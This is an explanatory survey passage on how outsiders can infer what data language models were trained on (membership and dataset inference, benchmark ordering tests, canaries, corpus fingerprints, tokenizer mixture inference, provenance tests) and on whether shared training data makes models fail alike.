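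The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester trains each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of the models train on any given text. This produces two sets of losses for the text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that didn't. The score is

p(L(x) | trained on x) / p(L(x) | not trained on x).

Suppose both sets of losses follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 2.9 for models that trained on the text and 3.0 for the others. If the tested model's loss on the text is 2.85, the score is about 2.7, which means that this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the text than if it didn't.

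### How dates inflated the early results

Researchers usually report how well these tests work as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Several early tests on large language models had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. But researchers had often chosen unseen texts written after the model's training cutoff, so a test could pick out the seen texts by their older topics. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed this with Min-K%, a test that uses only the least probable tokens in a text. For the Pythia models, its AUC was nearly 0.7 when the unseen Wikipedia articles were newer than the seen ones, and about 0.5 when both came from the same period.

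Maini and colleagues then replaced the older articles, which the models had seen in training, with Wikipedia text from the same period, which Pythia's developers had held out. The AUC was still 0.7, although the models had trained on neither the held-out text nor the newer articles.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. No test had an AUC above 0.6, except on GitHub code. One reason is that the models were trained on most texts only about once, among a huge number of others. Another is that texts outside the training data usually overlap with it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, compared with 76.9% for GitHub code.

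Shared training data makes these tests even harder. A good reference model should have trained on similar text but not on the text being tested. Duan and colleagues note that this is difficult to arrange because developers tend to collect whatever is available on the web. If both models trained on the same page, both would predict it well, and comparing them would not reveal that the page was in the training data.

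### Stronger tests

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the weak results came from methods that used little compute. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on parts of C4, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. For models that saw each text once and trained on 20 tokens per weight, an established rule of thumb, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend by model size. But it reached 0.75 for a model with 140 million weights that trained on about 1 million texts instead of the 7 million the rule implies. When every model trained on the same number of texts, the test worked better on larger models. Repetition also made texts easier to detect, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.57 after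 the first of ten passes through its data to 0.80 after the last.

The highest scores were more reliable. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in its training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The method works, but it requires training 128 copies of the model, which nobody could afford to do for a current commercial model.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a larger and more realistic training run. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were similar in source, length and difficulty. The released model had seen the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it was an almost ideal reference model.

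For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.77. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted ones. Without a reference model, no test had an AUC above 0.57.

A low detection rate is a serious problem when few of the candidate documents were in the training data. Suppose a tester checks 100,000 documents and the model trained on 200 of them. If the test flags about 4% of the documents the model trained on and about 1% of the others, it would flag about eight of the 200 and about 998 of the rest, so over 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

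Documents are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. The test caught 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, compared with 6% of those inserted once. Pages that recur in many Common Crawl snapshots may therefore be easier to detect than pages that appear only once. Banaei and colleagues also ran the official post-training on both models, and 89% of the average effect remained. Post-training alone would not prevent someone from testing a chatbot if they could get its probabilities.

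*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two sets changed AUCs by up to 0.42. Curated mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K, were much easier to detect than other text. That could help outsiders, because many post-training datasets include GSM8K, but they couldn't tell from this alone which of those datasets a developer had used.

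### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from many documents can add up to strong evidence about a collection. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between the inserted and held-out documents in a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. With n pairs, the average gap is about 0.71√n standard errors above zero, which is 2.6 for 13 pairs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of 1.64, so with 13 pairs it would detect the collection about 80% of the time. The number of pairs needed depends on the reference model. With a released checkpoint from before the mid-training stage, the test needed 87 pairs.

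Maini and colleagues' method, dataset inference, combines evidence in this way without requiring a near-copy of the model. An author who suspects that a developer used her books would proceed as follows:

1. She supplies published passages and a comparison set that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts of the same books.
2. A tester computes 52 membership scores for each passage. Using half of the passages, the tester fits a linear model that learns which scores best separate the two sets.
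3. The tester applies this linear model to the other half and uses a t-test to check whether the average results for the published and unpublished passages differ.

Given 1,000 passages of training text and 1,000 of held-out text, the method distinguished the two sets in all 20 parts of The Pile. It raised no false alarms when both sets were held-out text. For over half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough.

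A suitable comparison set is hard to find because it must stay private and closely resemble the suspect set. Otherwise, the test will pick up differences in date or style, as the early membership tests did. An author may have unpublished drafts to use, but there is no unpublished version of Common Crawl.

Corpora with a sharp quality cutoff offer another source of comparison text. For DCLM, Shi and colleagues matched pages just above the quality classifier's threshold with pages just below it. An outsider could use these pairs to test whether a model was trained on DCLM. If the model predicted the pages just above the threshold better, that would point to DCLM rather than to another corpus with many of the same pages. The builders of another corpus would have had no reason to favour pages on one side of DCLM's threshold.

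Two newer methods examine only the text a model outputs. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes one that works if the developer trained on at least half of the dataset. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another, in which the tester fine-tunes the model on part of the dataset and measures how much its answers on the rest change. The answers change more if the model was already trained on the dataset. This method worked on some commercial models, but it requires the company to let customers fine-tune the model.

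### The ordering test

A benchmark is usually a file of questions in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than a shuffled copy. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The tester shuffles the questions m times and counts the number of shuffled versions, k, that the model finds more probable than the published version. The p-value is

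p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose there are 99 shuffled versions. If the model was not trained on the file, the published version is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it comes first with probability 1/100. If it comes first, k is 0 and p is 0.01. If 30 shuffled versions rank above it, p is 0.31, which is no evidence that the model was trained on the file.

Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into 50 pieces and shuffle the questions within each one. For each piece, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

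To check how well the test works, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks. The test missed the three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data but found all seven that appeared at least ten times. For TruthfulQA, which appeared ten times, the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In another experiment, the test became reliable when a benchmark appeared around four times.

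The researchers then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on public benchmarks and found little evidence that the models were trained on them. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions (p = 0.001), but that result is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found more contamination, flagging every model except the base version of Gemma. Some of these benchmarks may not be in random order. XQuAD, for instance, groups questions about the same passage, and a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. But the same effect should have appeared in Gemma's base model, which counts against this explanation.

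If two models assign a higher probability to the same random ordering of a dataset's examples than to other orderings, they almost certainly learned from copies of the same file. But the test can't detect a dataset that was reordered before training, and developers usually shuffle their training examples, so it would rarely reveal that two models had learned from the same instruction dataset. It would also miss benchmark questions scattered through a merged dataset.

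### Marks placed in advance

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference is too weak to use as proof. A convincing test needs a known false-alarm rate, and finding that rate would require knowing what the developer trained on or retraining the model without the disputed text. They instead recommend planting random "canary" text before publication, watermarking the data, or getting the model to reproduce the disputed text.

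*DyePack* describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, using only the model's answers. The benchmark's creators add marked questions and randomly choose a target answer for each mark. A model trained on the benchmark tends to give those answers. With five marks and four possible target answers for each, a model that has never seen the benchmark has a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about 0.1%, of matching all five.

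Random marks are the most promising way to prove that a closed model was trained on a particular dataset, but they only work if someone marked the data before the developer collected it. So they can't help with C4, GSM8K or the older Common Crawl snapshots.

### Traces of a corpus in a model's writing

Corpora built from the same web archive still differ enough for a computer to tell them apart. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 75% of the time when choosing among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 33% for random guessing. When choosing between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 87% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

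Some clues come from how builders process pages. DCLM's text extractor, for example, often puts blank lines between sentences. The datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. When a language model rewrote the C4 and FineWeb passages with little formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell to 66%.

These traces survive training. Mansour and Heckel generated thousands of passages, each from a single starting token, using three base models each trained on one of three datasets (RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu). The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, matched 89% of the passages to the dataset behind the model that wrote them, almost the same as its accuracy on the corpora themselves.

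The method also gave roughly correct proportions for two models trained on known mixtures of sources. Its main error was to label some other Common Crawl text as C4. A classifier of this kind can only label a model's text as one of the corpora the classifier was trained on, even if the model's developer used something else.

Chatbots are harder to study because they usually respond to a single starting token with a greeting. Mansour and Heckel instead gave seven chat models prompts from OpenHermes 2.5 and trained classifiers to tell each pair of models apart. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A much stronger classifier was wrong 30% of the time. These two models were easier to tell apart on prompts from two other instruction datasets.

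One possible explanation is that DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 such answers, the accuracy of a classifier separating it from GPT-4o fell from 97% to 80%. This shows that training on another model's answers can make the two models' writing more alike, but not that DeepSeek did so. Its model could also have picked up GPT-4o's style from other datasets or from web pages.

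### Estimating the mixture

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied a broader version of this approach to 92 open base models. Each model wrote 5,000 to 10,000 passages without a prompt, and another language model sorted them into categories such as web text, code and books. The share of web text in a model's output correlated at 0.92 with the documented share in its training data. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, were less reliable.

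A high correlation means the ranking of models is roughly right, though the estimate for any one model could be too high or too low. The method also needs a base model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely offer for their latest systems. Even a perfect estimate would not identify a dataset, because two training sets could each be 80% web text and have no pages in common.

Outsiders can study closed models through their tokenizers, which companies often publish so that customers can estimate costs. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (in English, mostly single letters) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent neighbours, "th" is the first merge. The finished tokenizer includes a list of all the merges in order.

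Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used these lists to work out what text the tokenizers were built from. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, such as English or Python code, and let cᵢ(p) be how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. At every step, the merged pair m must have been at least as frequent as any other pair p:

Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p).

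Suppose "th" makes up 2% of all pairs in English and 0.5% in code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.2% in English and 3% in code. If α is the share of English and "th" was merged before the double space, then

2α + 0.5(1 − α) ≥ 0.2α + 3(1 − α),

so English made up at least 58% of the text. Thousands of later merges narrow the range. The samples never match the real data exactly, so the researchers look for the shares that violate these conditions least.

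In tests with known mixtures, estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of source, such as books and web pages. The researchers estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer and around 60% of the text used to build Claude's tokenizer at the time, and that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's was not in English. The estimates for these commercial tokenizers are probably less accurate than the test results, because the researchers had to guess what the developers' code and web text looked like.

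A tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's, because developers build the tokenizer separately and sometimes reuse someone else's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges are no evidence of what text Llama 3 was trained on.

### Does one model derive from another?

Two models may behave alike because one is a modified copy of the other or because developers trained both on similar data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a common test that measures how often two models predict the same next token and checks whether they agree more often than models known to be unrelated. The test doesn't show which model came first, although another method can determine this from the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends such comparisons to several possible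 ancestors at once, using 455 Hugging Face models with documented family links.

Shared data can make the results of such tests misleading. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. The unrelated models used for comparison should therefore also be trained on similar data. Otherwise, a tester could mistake the effects of shared data for evidence of shared weights.

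Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. Models memorize recent training text slightly better than earlier text. Developers usually shuffle the data, so a model trained separately on the same documents shouldn't reflect the original model's training order. They therefore measure the correlation between each text's position in the original model's training run and the probability the suspect model gives it. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models. A Pythia model trained separately on nearly the same data showed almost no correlation.

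The test can also work on text alone. The original developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough. But all versions of the test require knowing the order of the training data, which outsiders have for Pythia and OLMo but not for GPT or Claude.

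*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need the training order. The tester needs next-token scores from the original model but only text from the suspect model. The test works only if the suspect model's developer hasn't altered that model's answers to evade it. An outsider could use the test to check whether a closed product derives from an open model, but not whether one closed model derives from another if neither company releases those scores.

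## What would make language models fail less alike?

Developers could train on different text or select different parts of the same text. Users could combine models whose errors are known to differ. Combining models has the best evidence, but the gains are small. Nobody seems to have shown that changing the training data makes the mistakes of two large language models less alike.

| Remedy | Dependency it reduces | What can stay shared | Main cost |
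|---|---|---|---|
| Train on different source text | The web archive | Wikipedia, public code, teacher models | Less text, and weaker results on everyday topics |
| Filter the same pages differently | The quality classifier | Whatever the archive contains or lacks | Possibly lower benchmark scores |
| Take instructions from original datasets | Merged datasets that repeat one another | Popular originals, teacher models | Tracing each dataset's ancestry |
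| Combine models with different errors | Reliance on any one model | Errors that most of the models make | Several model calls per question, and test data to choose the models |

### Different source text

The Common Pile consists of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books and video transcripts. Much of this text is rare in other corpora, although the dataset's builders wanted to avoid copyright problems, not to make models err differently.

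*The Common Pile v0.1* reports results for two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 54.7% on 11 tests, against 53.4% for the first Llama. The one trained on 2 trillion averaged 57.4%, against 55.8% for Llama 2. Both Comma models did much worse than the Llamas on HellaSwag, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

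The larger drawback is the limited supply of text. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3%. The Common Pile is too small for a run that long. Even the 2-trillion-token run repeated some sources up to 16 times.

Comma's training data also overlaps with other models' data. Stack Exchange, The Stack v2, Wikipedia and its sister sites, and pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots supplied about 44% of the tokens for the first model. The builders ran a version of the DCLM quality classifier on the Common Crawl pages, but set the threshold so low that it removed only noise. They also included versions of GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF in the training data.

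Comma's builders measured its accuracy but not whether its mistakes differ from Llama's. Anyone could test this, because both models are free to download. Comma's design closely follows Llama's, so if their mistakes were unusually different, the training data would be a likely reason.

*Common Corpus* describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens that is even less like the usual web text. Web pages make up under 4% of it, while books, newspapers and other cultural works make up 44%. Just over half of the tokens are not in English. Much of the text comes from scans, so it contains misread words. *The Common Pile* compares identical small models trained on several corpora. On tests in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage, the model trained on it averaged 37.6%, compared with 40.8% for the Common Pile and 43.7% for FineWeb.

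According to its builders, Anthropic already uses Common Corpus. If most other developers adopted it too, it would become another common-mode dependency.

### Different choices from the same material

Ma and colleagues, who compared the DCLM classifier with a method that picks pages for variety, call their method leverage-score sampling. An embedding model first turns each page into a list of numbers. The page's score is

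Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ),

where the sum runs over independent directions in the space of possible pages. Here zᵢ is how far the page points in direction i, σᵢ² is the share of the already chosen content that lies in that direction, and λ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose 90% of the chosen content lies in one direction, such as news, and 10% in another, such as code. A pure news page scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a pure code page scores 1/0.1, or 10. The method picks the pages with the highest scores and then updates the shares.

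The method's selections were 21% more varied than random ones by the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of completely different documents that would have the same variety. The effect on accuracy was small. A model trained on half of a cleaned snapshot averaged 48.2% on seven tests with the half this method chose and 47.7% with a random half.

A different filter makes two models' training data less alike only if just one of the developers uses it. If both ran leverage-score sampling on the same snapshot, they would probably choose many of the same pages.

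Li and colleagues used their family tree of post-training datasets in a similar way. They took instructions only from datasets with no known parents and removed near-copies with MinHash. The remaining 570,000 instructions had a Vendi score (a measure of variety) of 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes 2.5 and 374 for MegaScience, a dataset twice as large. They did not compare the performance of models trained on these datasets.

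A dataset can be varied and still resemble other datasets. Li and colleagues gave priority to originals with many direct descendants, which other developers are most likely to have used already. Someone who wanted to reduce overlap with other models would favour originals with few descendants. The instructions also need answers, and if those come from a popular teacher model, the dependence on that teacher remains.

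### Combining models from several companies

Common advice for getting independent answers is to use models from different companies, and some evidence supports it. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and found error correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

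But the company that made a model is only a rough guide to whether it will fail differently from others. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which some models propose findings about a claim and another audits them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge model's verdicts. Ghanem recommends measuring the correlation between models, and doing so again whenever a developer updates one.

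Even a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a mixture will beat its best member. Suppose two models' estimates are right on average. The better model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the other's have a standard deviation of k, and the correlation between them is r. The average of the two estimates has a variance of (1 + k² + 2rk)/4, which is below 1 only if

k² + 2rk < 3.

Averaging helps only if k is below about 1.3 when r = 0.5, or below about 1.1 when r = 0.8. A simple average therefore works best when the models are about equally good.

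Adding more models has a limit too. Turkmen and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and assume that every model has the same accuracy α and that a shared factor makes some questions harder for all of them. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the best possible voting rule approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to fail. (This is higher than the correlation between their right-or-wrong scores.) With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.55, the average in the medical experiment, the group would still be wrong 12.8% of the time, however many models it had.

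Four studies compared combinations of models with a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a majority vote of 15 models. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) describes a program that learned to choose among the answers of seven models. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, combined three of 11 small open models, and Turkmen and colleagues combined five of their 12.

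| Study | Best single model | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| *Wavering Oracles* | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Teng and colleagues | 71.9%, voting over three samples | 74.7% if chosen by accuracy, 75.5% if also chosen for different errors |
| Turkmen and colleagues | 83.1%, in one run | 83.0% if chosen by accuracy, 83.7% if also chosen for different errors |

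For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing models partly for their different errors helped in both studies that tried it, but by less than a percentage point. In Teng and colleagues' study, most of the improvement came simply from combining accurate models. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better on its own than the combined models, averaging 79.1% on the same tests.

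Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models on Fermi questions and found none significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The error of a five-model mixture had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error, but only −0.10 with how correlated their errors were. Having copies of a model discuss their answers made the answers much more alike but did not reduce the error they shared.

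A trained rule for combining answers may make better use of a weaker model that makes different errors from the others. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the weight such a rule gave each of 15 models correlated with how independent that model's errors were (0.48) but not with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, even the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

Mixing models also leaves much of their similarity in place. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) measures how much 11 models from three companies concentrate their citations on the same works. Using all 11 equally left 72% of the excess overlap, the best single model left 60%, and the best mixture left just over half.

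These results suggest using the most accurate model available and adding others only if tests on similar questions show that they help. For some tasks, a check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as looking up a software package in its registry, is a better safeguard.

### The case for sharing

Separate corpora would have drawbacks. Small developers can't afford to crawl and clean the web themselves, and without shared corpora many open models would be worse or wouldn't exist. Sharing also makes faults easier to find. Outsiders noticed the wrong scores and leaked test questions in UltraFeedback because anyone could download it. And once the builder of a shared dataset fixes a fault, everyone who downloads it afterwards gets the correction.

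It is less clear how well corrections reach earlier users. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the list, withdrew it and released a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 suspect links. It also gave people who had the old version a way to find and delete those links, but nobody seems to have counted how many did.

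The new version had no effect on image generators already trained on the old one, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion. Each training example slightly changes a model's weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so the finished model has no separate entry for each example that someone could delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the bad examples, which is expensive. Further training can suppress unwanted behaviour but may not remove everything the model learned.

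Removing a dataset doesn't remove copies of its data from other datasets. *Common Corpus* mentions that Hugging Face took down MATH after a copyright complaint. Any datasets that had copied problems from MATH would keep them until their builders acted. A correction to MATH could reach those datasets only if their builders heard about it and knew that their data came from MATH.

### What developers gain and who bears the cost

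In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a choice can be best for each firm and still leave them all worse off. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluators, who are slightly less accurate. In some cases, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But they would make better hires overall if both used their own evaluators, because two separate rankings are less likely to overlook the same good applicant.

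A similar problem could arise with training data. Suppose two developers can each use a shared corpus, which gives a model an error rate of 10%, or build their own, which gives 12%. The correlation between their models' errors is 0.5 if both use the shared corpus and 0.2 if both build their own. By the formula for joint failure, both models would be wrong on 5.5% of questions with the shared corpus but only 3.6% with separate ones.

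Each developer would still choose the shared corpus, because customers and benchmarks usually evaluate one model at a time. That choice would benefit people who use only one model, but it would harm those who use one model to check the other, and anyone whom both models wrongly reject.

Separate corpora are not always better, even for people who use both models. If each developer built its own corpus and the resulting models each had an error rate of 20%, both would be wrong on the same 7.2% of questions, which is worse than with the shared corpus. Customers who buy several models for cross-checking could compare how often the models fail together, as well as how accurate each one is, to give developers a reason to make their models differ.
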